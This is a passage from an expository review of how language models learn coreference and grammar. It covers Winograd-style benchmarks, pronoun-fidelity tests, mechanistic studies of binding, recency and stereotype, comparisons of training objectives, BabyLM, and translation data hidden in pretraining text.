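Rules about gender, number and distance give the same answer for both sentences, so they always get one wrong. People get both right because they know that large things don't fit into small ones. The original set had 273 such problems.

Language models proved well suited to these problems. One method, from 2018, replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "because the trophy was too small" and "because the suitcase was too small". The model needs no coreference labels, since it only has to judge which wording is more likely. Later, researchers asked larger models what the pronoun referred to. Accuracy came close to that of people, and by 2023 some of the challenge's creators had declared it solved, as Porada (2025) recounts in the doctoral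 dissertation *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*.

This success may not have reflected a general ability. The problems had been public for years, and according to a 2023 estimate, the training text of Llama and other models may contain up to 30% of them. Word associations can also give the answer away. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in their own test in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. In one of their sentences, a janitor warns about a wet floor that somebody would have to mop again. "Janitor" is associated with "mop" far more than "child" is, so a model can pick the janitor without following the sentence.

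WinoGrande, a set of thousands of problems that crowdworkers wrote in the style of Winograd schemas, was meant to be harder to solve in this way. A program filtered out problems that simple classifiers could answer from statistical patterns. In one problem, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must work out who "he" is in "he had less time to get ready for school". Models came to do well on this set too, although it seems to have leaked into training text much less than the original schemas.

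### Hard puzzles and ordinary text

People who test systems with such puzzles usually assume that a system that can solve the hard cases can also solve the easy ones. Porada checked this with 11 datasets, converting all of them into the task of choosing which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. Five contained Winograd-style puzzles. The other six came from existing text, such as news, conversations and Wikipedia.

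Porada tested the base model Llama 3.1 8B with no solved examples in the prompt. With the question format from the GPT-3 paper, it did better than a system of hand-written rules on all the datasets, though there were exceptions with other formats. This result is good evidence that word prediction alone can produce coreference that is usable outside puzzles too.

Porada then compared a larger, instruction-tuned Llama, which received 32 solved examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a system trained on the OntoNotes coreference labels. The table shows the percentage of pronouns for which each chose the right candidate.

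| System | OntoGUM (mixed genres) | PreCo (English exam texts) | Original Winograd problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 90 | 94 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84 | 88 | 82 |
| Both combined | 90 | 95 | 84 |

The assumption was wrong. Maverick did better on ordinary text, while Llama did better on four of the five puzzle sets, including WinoGrande. The fifth set, KnowRef-60K, consists of altered forum posts and may be more like ordinary text.

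The combined system uses Maverick's answer if Maverick has linked the pronoun to more than one other expression, and Llama's answer otherwise. On each of these datasets, the combined system was at least as accurate as the better of the two models, which suggests that Maverick is better at handling people and things that a text mentions often, and Llama those it mentions rarely. However, the gains were only a point or two.

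Porada tested whether Llama was overlooking simple grammatical clues. On another dataset, stating the candidates' grammatical gender in the prompt raised accuracy from 86% to 87%, and stating whether they were singular or plural lowered it to 85%. Stating the correct answer raised it to 99%, so the model did take such statements into account. A more promising explanation, which Porada offers only as a hypothesis, is that a Winograd problem requires only judging which noun fits better in the pronoun's place. Word prediction trains a model to make that judgement, but in ordinary text the antecedent is not always the noun that fits best.

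The dissertation's wider argument comes from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. Two measures of the same ability should rank systems in the same order, but these tests rank them differently. Researchers should also agree on what they are measuring, but coreference datasets differ on what counts as coreference and even on which words belong to an expression. For "a young man of large fortune", some annotators mark the whole phrase and others only "man".

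Comparisons between systems have a similar problem. When Porada gave five coreference systems comparable underlying language models, most of the progress reported over five years disappeared, because much of it had come from better language models rather than better methods for coreference.

A good score on one of these tests is thus evidence about only one kind of text under one definition of coreference, and a bad score may reflect a disagreement about definitions.

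### Prompted models and trained systems

Full coreference resolution is harder than choosing between two candidates, because a system has to find all the relevant expressions in a document and group those that refer to the same thing. In 2023, Le and Ritter found, according to Porada, that prompted models could compete with trained systems when the prompt already marked the expressions. When the models had to find the expressions themselves, they did worse than trained systems but better than older rule-based ones. Another group, using a different prompt, got poor results in 2024.

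The same year, Gan and colleagues read through models' answers by hand. Many looked right, but the models still scored badly on standard benchmarks. We would expect this if part of the score depends on annotation conventions. A model can't learn from ordinary text whether annotators mark "man" or "a young man of large fortune", but training on labels teaches this along with coreference itself. But conventions can't explain the whole gap. Maverick also beat Llama on the two-candidate questions, where mention boundaries hardly matter, and it did so on PreCo, whose annotators followed different guidelines from those of OntoNotes.

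Scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested models on pronouns with only one sensible antecedent, and Llama 3.1 scored 43% with one kind of prompt and 90% with another. A low score from a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

The most recent comparisons come from an annual contest in resolving coreference in many languages. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) reports that large language models were behind that year's best specialised system "by a large margin". The organisers thought it too early to dismiss the language models, because public chatbots seemed to handle coreference fairly well in everyday use and the winning system had been tuned on these datasets for years, compared with months for the language-model entries.

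A year later the gap was much smaller. The best language-model entry scored 74.32 out of 100 and the winner, a specialised system, scored 77.11, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026). *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) describes the winner. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau, 2026) describes the language-model entry, which is based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

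Bourgois and colleagues trained Gemma further on labelled coreference data, first on all the languages together and then on each dataset separately. Their score suggests that a general language model is a good starting point for learning the annotators' task, but because of the extra training, it doesn't measure what a model learns from word prediction alone. The organisers saw a clear advantage for language-model entries with further training over those without it.

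### One more person in the story

Gautam and colleagues devised a simpler test that avoids the disputes over annotation. It measures what they call pronoun fidelity, the ability to keep using the right pronoun for someone after the text has established it. A typical item begins with an accountant who has eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full". It ends with "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns", and the answer is "her".

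The researchers built more than five million such items from templates, using 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. Between the two sentences they could insert up to five more about a second person with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer who needed coffee "because their day had started very early". The added sentences don't make the answer ambiguous. Two people, one of them an author, filled in 600 items, and each made one mistake.

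The main experiments used base models, including BERT, RoBERTa, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2, so the results are direct evidence about what models learn from word prediction. For each item, the researchers filled the blank with each of four pronouns and counted the version with the highest probability as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

When no other sentence came in between, every model did better than guessing, and the best, a variant of BERT called MosaicBERT, reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she" and lower still for "they" and "xe". Adding one sentence about another person cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

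Models trained on next-word prediction got steadily worse as the researchers added more sentences. With five, Llama 2 70B was right 37% of the time. Models that can use both earlier and later words did worst with one added sentence and then partly recovered. One of them, MosaicBERT, was right 87% of the time with five, although it has only 137 million parameters. Gautam and colleagues suggest that models of this second kind may connect the two mentions of the accountant more closely, and that next-word prediction may encourage models to rely on recent words, but they didn't test either idea.

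To study the mistakes, the researchers recorded which pronoun each model chose when given only the final sentence. If a model chose "his" for the accountant there, answering "his" despite the earlier "her" looks like a return to a stereotype, while "their" looks like a repetition of the taxpayer's pronoun. These two kinds of mistake made up 74% to 93% of the errors that the researchers could classify. In next-word models, the share of repetitions rose to almost 85% as the text included more sentences about the other person. Within a family, larger models generally did better, but a larger share of their errors were repetitions and a smaller share were returns to a stereotype.

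Gautam and colleagues point out a loophole in their test. The correct pronoun is always the first one in the text, so a model that repeated the first pronoun would score 100%. This makes high scores hard to interpret. The low scores are more informative, because a model that scores 37% is not consistently matching pronouns to the right person or repeating the first pronoun.

### Binding, repetition and stereotype

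We can't tell from a model's behaviour alone what causes these errors. A model that answers "his" for a technician may be following a stereotype or repeating a "his" from elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes inside models.

In their main example, a text uses "they" for a technician and then mentions that a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept deeply. The last sentence is "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The researchers consider three mechanisms, each of which gives a different answer:

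- Binding connects the technician with the pronoun that the text gave, so it predicts "they".
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun, so it predicts "she".
- Stereotype goes by the occupation alone and predicts "he".

Their method refines activation patching. Replacing a whole vector would transfer everything it encodes, so they tried to replace only the part that carries one mechanism. That part need not correspond to particular numbers in the vector. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the pronoun depends on their difference and the topic on their sum. In one text the vector is (3, 1), with a difference of 2 and a sum of 4. In another it is (2, 6), with a difference of −4 and a sum of 8. To transfer the second text's pronoun to the first but keep the first text's topic, the new vector needs a difference of −4 and a sum of 4, which makes it (0, 4). Copying either number from the second vector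 into the first would not produce this.

The researchers therefore trained a rotation $R$, which re-expresses each vector along new directions, and learned how many of those directions to replace:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the text under study and $h_{\text{source}}$ from a second text. The list $m$ has a 1 for each direction to replace and a 0 for each to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies lists number by number. After the replacement, the model continues with $h'$.

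For binding, one example changes the customer's pronoun to "he" and takes the replacement from a text in which the technician is "she". If the replaced part carries the connection between the technician and the pronoun, the answer should change to "she". Each mechanism's score is the share of cases in which the model's answer after the replacement is the one expected under that mechanism.

Trinley and colleagues did this with six models. The best scores ranged from 62% to 100% for binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for stereotype. No mechanism was strongest in every model. They conclude that all three are active at once.

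The evidence that the three are separate is weaker. In the second text of that example, "she" is both the technician's pronoun and the most recent one, so a change to "she" could also come from recency. The researchers checked for overlap by applying the rotation trained for one mechanism to the examples designed for the others. Recency was distinct from the other two, but binding and stereotype were never clearly distinct from each other. That is plausible, since both start from the word "technician". Because the rotations are trained, part of a high score may come from the training rather than from the model, as with probes.

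### What the 91–99.5% means

In a further experiment with ten models, Trinley and colleagues asked how the mechanisms combine. They replaced whole vectors this time, recorded how each model divided its probability among "he", "she" and "they", and fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives each pronoun $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,[a=g] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s].$$

Binding predicts the pronoun $g$, recency predicts $r$, and stereotype predicts $s$. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, and the weights $w$ determine how strongly each mechanism counts. The scores become probabilities the same way a probe's scores do.

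With made-up weights of 2 for binding, 2.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype, a model would give "they" a probability of 0.33, "she" 0.55 and "he" 0.12 in the technician example. It would still predict "she", even though it had linked the technician to "they".

The combined formula matched the models' probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. From these scores, the paper claims that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of behaviour, but that isn't the percentage of answers the formula predicts correctly. High scores are also fairly easy to get on this measure, since a formula with binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98.

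Leaving out binding hardly affected the match, changing the similarity by at most 0.024 and improving it in two models. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually reduced the similarity most. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on these two shortcuts and that binding contributes little. That may be right, but the formula gives the shortcuts an advantage. Binding has a single weight, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, which also lets them absorb a general preference for "he".

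Their experiments on attention heads suggest that the connection between person and pronoun plays a larger role. They looked for heads that carry the technician's pronoun to the blank and then switched them off. In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, removing 11 such heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. These tests used only 50 examples each, but the Qwen result fits the idea that a competing mechanism can override a correct answer that is available in the model.

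All ten models are instruction-tuned, so the study can't show that word prediction alone produced this mixture. The 2024 experiments make that likely, because base models made the same two kinds of mistake. The 2026 study also used only English templates with at most one sentence about another person.

### The rule and the shortcut

We would expect such a mixture from the training objective. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she", and repeating the latest pronoun is right 90% of the time in its training text. As in the example of John and the watch, this reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0.47. Tracking which person is meant would reduce it to 0.14 if it were right 98% of the time, so a model can achieve over 60% of this reduction without tracking anyone.

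Once a model has learned the shortcut, learning the rule can reduce its loss by only the remaining 0.33 bits. That is still an incentive to learn the rule, but a small model may never do so. Relying on stereotypes also lowers the average loss. If the training text mostly uses "he" for technicians, "he" is the better guess whenever the context hasn't yet determined the pronoun.

A model also has no reason to drop a shortcut altogether after learning the rule. As long as it tracks people imperfectly, the latest pronoun remains a useful clue, and a good predictor weights each clue by how reliable it has been in the training text. But in the test items with an added sentence about someone else, the latest pronoun is always wrong. A model can therefore predict ordinary text very well and fail most of a test that people find trivial.

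### Do newer models still fail?

More recent models learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tests whether this helps with pronouns. It compares six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to versions that the company DeepSeek trained further, mostly on worked solutions in mathematics, programming and logic.

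With extra training, accuracy averaged over six datasets rose by 31% of its original value. But it ended only slightly above chance on the datasets where chance is a meaningful baseline, and adding a sentence about another person still lowered it. Part of the gain was unrelated to pronouns, because the training also taught models to answer the question. Five of the six original models had no instruction tuning and often failed to answer at all. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was already instruction-tuned. It gained less on coreference and got worse on two of the three tests of pronoun fidelity.

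Gautam also read 116 of the chains of reasoning that had led to newly correct answers and judged 78% of them plausible. Some of these relied on stereotypes about names or on the position of words in the sentence, so writing out the steps doesn't prevent a model from using shortcuts.

These studies of pronoun fidelity are good evidence that a model trained on word prediction can have a working mechanism for coreference and still give unreliable answers. But none of them tested the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the results don't show that those models still make such mistakes.

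## Does the ability come from the objective, the architecture or the data?

Van Duijn and colleagues attribute abilities such as coreference to "the model's architecture and training on different objectives". The phrase leaves out a third possible cause, the training text. To separate the effects of the three, researchers change one and try to keep the other two fixed.

### Four tasks for one network

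Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this for the objective. They used LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and a collection of 5 million English sentences with German translations. They trained separate networks on four tasks:

- Language modelling: predict each word from the words on one side of it. One network worked forwards and another backwards, and the researchers joined their vectors. They also trained a larger network that only worked forwards.
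- Translation: turn the English sentence into German.
- Skip-thought: produce a neighbouring sentence from the same text.
- Autoencoding: take in a sentence and reproduce it.

They then trained one set of probes on the networks' vectors to identify word classes, using the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, and another to identify 1,327 "supertags". A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag for "repaired" in "she repaired the watch" records that the verb takes a subject on its left and an object on its right.

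The table shows the percentage of correct tags for the better of each network's two layers. The probes learned from either all the labelled sentences or 1% of them (a few hundred).

| Training task | Word classes, all labels | Word classes, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
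| Language modelling, forwards only | 94.7 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| No training | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Each word's commonest tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

Bidirectional language modelling scored highest in every column. Even when trained on 1 million sentences, it beat translation trained on 5 million and skip-thought trained on 63 million. Autoencoding did worst of the trained networks on most measures, probably because a network can copy a sentence without learning any grammar. Zhang and Bowman point out that language modelling gives the network feedback on every word, and that this may suit it to tests that require a tag for every word.

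The paper's title needs a qualification, though, because the translation network read the whole English sentence, while the forward language model had only the words to the left. On supertags, the forward model scored 8 points lower than the translation network. It also scored lower than an untrained network that could use the words on both sides. So on this test, having the words on both sides mattered more than whether the network was trained to translate or to predict words.

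### What an untrained network can do

The untrained network's parameters, including its word vectors, were random numbers, yet a probe trained on all the labels got 93.8% of word classes right. Hewitt and Liang found something similar with ELMo, but their baseline used word vectors from a trained model.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector. The untrained networks did better at this than any of the trained ones, so training had made the vectors more useful for predicting grammar even though they recorded the exact words less well. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the labels, it had much less to memorise, and the untrained network's score fell to 74.5%, lower than the score from giving each word its most common tag. The best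 trained network's score fell by less than 3 points.

The architecture also affects where researchers find grammar. In nearly all the networks, including the untrained ones (93.8% against 90.3%), the first layer gave better results for word classes than the second. Finding word classes in a low layer is therefore weak evidence that they resulted from training.

### Guessing the sum of the letters

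If prediction teaches grammar because grammar helps to guess words, a senseless objective should teach much less. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained the 12-layer BERT on the same books and Wikipedia text with five different objectives. The first was ordinary masked-word prediction. In the second, the model had to spot words that the researchers had shuffled or replaced. The others were meant to make no linguistic sense:

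- First letter: give only the first character of the hidden word.
- Character sum: add up the numbers that computers use to store the word's characters, divide by five and give the remainder. For "watch" the sum is 535 and the answer is 0. For "shop" it is 442 and the answer is 2.
- Random: give a number from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random.

They then trained probes on 100,000 labelled sentences per property. These are some of the results, in percent, for each model's best layer. The figures for an untrained BERT come from earlier work by another group.

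| Property of the sentence | Masked word | Altered words | First letter | Character sum | Random | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its main phrases | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
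| A noun or verb replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |

The model trained to predict character sums was the best at telling singular subjects from plural ones. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the training text and model size may matter more than the objective, and they speculate that models mainly learn which words occur together.

But the character-sum task has more linguistic content than it appears to. The answer depends on the hidden word, so the best way to find it is to work out which words are likely there. If $f(w)$ is the remainder for word $w$, the best possible prediction for remainder $k$ in context $c$ is

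$$p(k \mid c) = \sum_{w:\, f(w)=k} p(w \mid c).$$

This adds up the probabilities of all the words with that remainder. A model that is good at masked-word prediction has everything it needs for this task, and grammar helps with both for the same reason. But this task provides less feedback, since the right answer carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with about 15 for a word from BERT's vocabulary.

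Some distinctions get lost, such as between "he" and "she", which both have a remainder of 0, and between "his" and "her", which both have a remainder of 4. A model trained on character sums would gain nothing directly from learning that "she" fits Mary better than "he". None of the nine probes tested coreference, so the experiment can't show whether the loss affects it.

The random task is the best test of a senseless objective because its answers contain no information about the text. The 12-layer model trained on it scored 13 to 16 points below the one trained on masked-word prediction at identifying tense and whether the subject was singular or plural. But the gap almost disappeared with eight layers, where the model trained on random answers reached 86.1% on tense and the one trained on masked-word prediction reached 85.9%. Random answers can't have taught the model about tense, so the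 probe probably learned to identify it mostly from the 100,000 labelled sentences, as Zhang and Bowman's probes did on untrained networks.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and Bowman compared tasks that differ in how much a network must infer from context, and the differences were largest when the probes were trained on few labels. Alajrami and Aletras compared four tasks that all require the model to judge which words fit, and trained their probes on plenty of labels. An objective has to reward using context to narrow down the possible words, but many different objectives can do that. The choice of objective mattered more when Alajrami and Aletras trained the models further on a standard set of language tasks. Models first trained on masked-word prediction then averaged 79.8, compared with 75.2 for the character sum and 56.4 for the random objective.

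### An extra objective for repeated names

Another way to study an objective is to add what it seems to lack. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, argued that a model can usually predict a hidden word from the words close by, so masked-word prediction does little to teach it to connect distant mentions of the same person. They trained a pretrained BERT further on both masked-word prediction and a second objective, and called the resulting model "CorefBERT".

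The method looks for nouns that occur more than once in a passage, such as "Claire", and hides one occurrence. The model then has to find the hidden word by pointing to another place in the passage where it stands. If $h_i$ is the vector at the hidden word and $h_j$ the vector at another position, the probability of pointing to position $j$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp\big((V \odot h_j) \cdot h_i\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((V \odot h_k) \cdot h_i\big)},$$

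where $V$ is a learned list of weights for the numbers in the vectors. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability on all the right places. If "Claire" stands at two other places and the model gives them 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$.

Ye and colleagues tested the model on questions about passages, and 78% of the questions require resolving coreference. All the models received further training on question answering before the test. Scores are out of 100 and measure how much a model's answer overlaps with the right one.

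| Model | Plain | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 68.6 | 73.0 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 82.1 | 82.8 |

Only part of the 4.4-point gain in the first row comes from the new objective. CorefBERT also dropped BERT's task of judging whether one passage followed another. Training BERT further without that task, with nothing else changed, raised its score on the development questions from 67.3 to 70.6. Hiding repeated nouns instead of random words gave 70.0, and adding the pointing task gave 72.3. The new objective therefore seems to add about 2 points.

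This suggests that BERT had not learned all it could about coreference from plain word prediction. But RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text without a coreference objective, did better than either CorefBERT model, and adding the objective to RoBERTa raised its score by only 0.7 points. On the original Winograd problems, RoBERTa got 83.2% right with or without the objective. Much of what BERT had missed could apparently be learned through ordinary masked-word prediction, with more text and longer training.

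CorefBERT isn't purely self-supervised either. Ye and colleagues found the nouns in Wikipedia with a word-class tagger trained on human-labelled data. The method also treats two occurrences of a noun as referring to the same thing, which is often wrong for a word like "book". It doesn't cover pronouns, which the researchers left for future work.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Sorodoc and colleagues found more antecedents with a probe on a transformer than with one on a recurrent network, though the transformer's probe was also larger. The difference seems smaller for grammar within a sentence. In 2024, Abhinav Patil and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of similar size on the same text. The transformers predicted words better, but the LSTMs did about as well on tests of grammar. The advantage of transformers is plausibly larger for coreference because an attention head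 can draw directly on a name many words back, while a recurrent network has to carry the name in its memory.

Building grammar into a network can make a larger difference. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on how networks learn to form English questions. "The girl who is singing has left" becomes "Has the girl who is singing left?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "has", to the front, rather than the first auxiliary in the sentence, "is". When the training examples fitted both rules, networks with a built-in tree structure favoured the correct one, unlike ordinary sequence networks. In another study the paper cites, building in sentence structure improved grammaticality judgements more than increasing the text from 1 million to 40 million words.

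The architecture can make a grammatical rule easier to learn. But LSTMs and transformers both learn a good deal of grammar without having word classes or antecedents built in, so neither design can fully explain the ability.

### Logic before English

A network's starting parameters are usually random, but they don't have to be. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a transformer with 254 million parameters on formal proofs. A typical step derives $Q$ from $P \rightarrow Q$ and $P$. The proofs contained no English, but they required the model to keep track of recurring symbols, which is a little like keeping track of people in a story. After 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, the researchers discarded the symbols' vectors, kept the layers and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

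They compared it with a model that started from random parameters and with models first trained on nested brackets or on procedures such as sorting. One of their tests was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Starting with logic made little difference to BLiMP scores. All four models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly improved. On 17 other tasks, including word forms, reading comprehension and manipulating strings, the model that started with logic averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the one that started with brackets, 77.3% for the one that started from random parameters and 76.8% for the one that started with procedures. The model that started with logic also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the one that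 started from random parameters.

The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80%, which may favour those models. Still, the comparison shows that architecture and data aren't cleanly separate causes. The four models had the same design and were trained on the same English text, but they acquired different skills because their parameters had different starting values. The random start was nearly as good for the grammar that BLiMP tests.

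### Knowing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues asked how much text a model needs to learn to represent a grammatical feature, and how much it needs to learn to rely on that feature when a simpler cue would also work.

The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They then trained each model further to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fitted two rules at once. For instance, every sentence in the first group might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also have "the" before "a", while those in the second had neither property. They then tested each model on sentences with only one of the two properties, to find out which rule it had learned. The full set of 20 such tasks, called MSGS, pairs each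 of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

They first checked that the models could learn each feature when the examples left no doubt about which feature to learn. Most could, even with little training text. But models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly at recognising whether a sentence contained an adjective, and had similar trouble telling "eager to" from "likely to", which look alike but have different grammar.

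When both rules fit the examples, though, the models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface rule. Only the publicly released RoBERTa used the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers also measured how much evidence would change a model's choice by replacing a few ambiguous examples with clear ones. The models trained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples were clear. Those trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those trained on 1 million never fully switched.

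The models differed in more than the amount of text. The researchers tried smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, and the public RoBERTa had learned from news, stories and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. But the idea that a model can have a feature without relying on it fits the evidence on pronouns. Models that could connect a person with the right pronoun often repeated the most recent pronoun instead.

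### A child's share of words

According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many as the main track of the BabyLM Challenge allows. In this contest, which began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, amounts meant to be realistic for a child. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the contest aims to close the gap in data efficiency between human and machine learners.

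With so little text, the objective seems to matter more. GPT-BERT, which combines next-word and masked-word prediction, won both main tracks in 2024, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that among models trained on 10 million words, the 2025 winner on language tasks changed which words it hid as training went on. That year's rules let models go through the text ten times, a kind of repetition no child gets.

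The fourth round, in 2026, has a new track for several languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), by a participant, reports that the best English BLiMP score posted in that track at the time of writing was 80.75%. Cheng and colleagues' models levelled off at about the same score after more than 10 billion tokens. The models and their training differ too much for a strict comparison, but the similar scores suggest that learning the grammar tested in BLiMP doesn't require a huge amount of text.

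*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the contest's 2026 tests, which include BLiMP, Winograd schemas and a task on keeping track of things in a text. Models are trained further on labelled examples before the Winograd test, so it doesn't measure coreference learned from word prediction alone.

### Taking sentences out of the text

A model that handles a construction correctly may have learned a general rule or picked up the construction from examples. To find out which, researchers delete the examples from the training data and train a new model on what remains. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered corpus training.

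Its example concerns subjects such as "the keys to the shop", where the verb must agree with "keys" even though "shop" is closer. The researcher removes every sentence with such a subject, then trains one model on the filtered text and an identical one on the full text. The filtered text still has simple subjects, as in "the keys are here", and phrases like "the keys to the shop" as objects. A model that combined the two could still choose "are" in "the keys to the shop are here". If the model trained on the filtered text chooses correctly about as often as the other, it must have generalised.

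The evidence that researchers remove is often a tiny share of the training data. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed the sentences that could directly teach a model what words like "herself" refer to in sentences such as "Mary's sister hurt herself". These were 0.067% of the sentences in a corpus of 100 million words. The sentences that could directly teach question formation were 0.22%.

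Removing everything is hard, however. *Under the Influence* (2026) also filtered out words like "herself". The first filter looked for the words' dictionary forms in automatically analysed text and missed many. The final filter searched for exact spellings, but according to the paper, some distorted forms of the filtered constructions may survive.

Models can learn rare constructions from more common, related ones. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) studied phrases like "a lovely three weeks", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained without any such phrases still preferred them to scrambled versions. They seem to have generalised from related phrases such as "a few weeks".

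*Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on BabyLM text were sensitive to the form of the "let alone" construction, even when related constructions were removed from that text. The construction's meaning requires the second item to be the harder one, as in "he can't run a mile, let alone a marathon". On tests of this meaning, the models were right 4.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is also far larger and instruction-tuned, so the gap doesn't show whether text, size or later training made the difference.

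These experiments are the best evidence that models do more than copy what their text contains, but they only work for narrow patterns. Removing all nouns or all pronouns from English would leave no language to test, so the method can only examine word classes and coreference one part at a time.

### Is the text really unlabelled?

Self-supervised training adds no labels, but the text may already contain some. Dictionaries on the web list "watch" as a noun and a verb, and grammar lessons explain what pronouns refer to. Research papers print tagged examples. Zhang and Bowman's paper shows the sentence "Soon she was running the office" with a Penn Treebank tag under each word, and a later model could easily have been trained on that page.

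*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) studied the same problem for translation. Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. The researchers used automatic tools to search its 780 billion tokens of training data for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages.

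They found two languages in 1.4% of the passages, and at least one sentence with its translation in 0.34%. Those translations came to more than 30 million sentence pairs. Of 100 English and French passages they checked by hand, 20 contained translations and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest mixed languages for other reasons, such as a French book title in an English article.

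The pairs were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of the French and English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It scored 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

To test whether PaLM's ability depended on these pairs, the researchers trained smaller versions with and without them. For the versions without them, they replaced the passages that contained translations, 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

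| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The small model lost more than half its score, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. Even when trained only on English, the larger model could translate to some extent, though only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak clues, such as similar words and scraps of other languages that the filters missed. They also note that their tools make errors and so removed most, but not all, of each kind of text.

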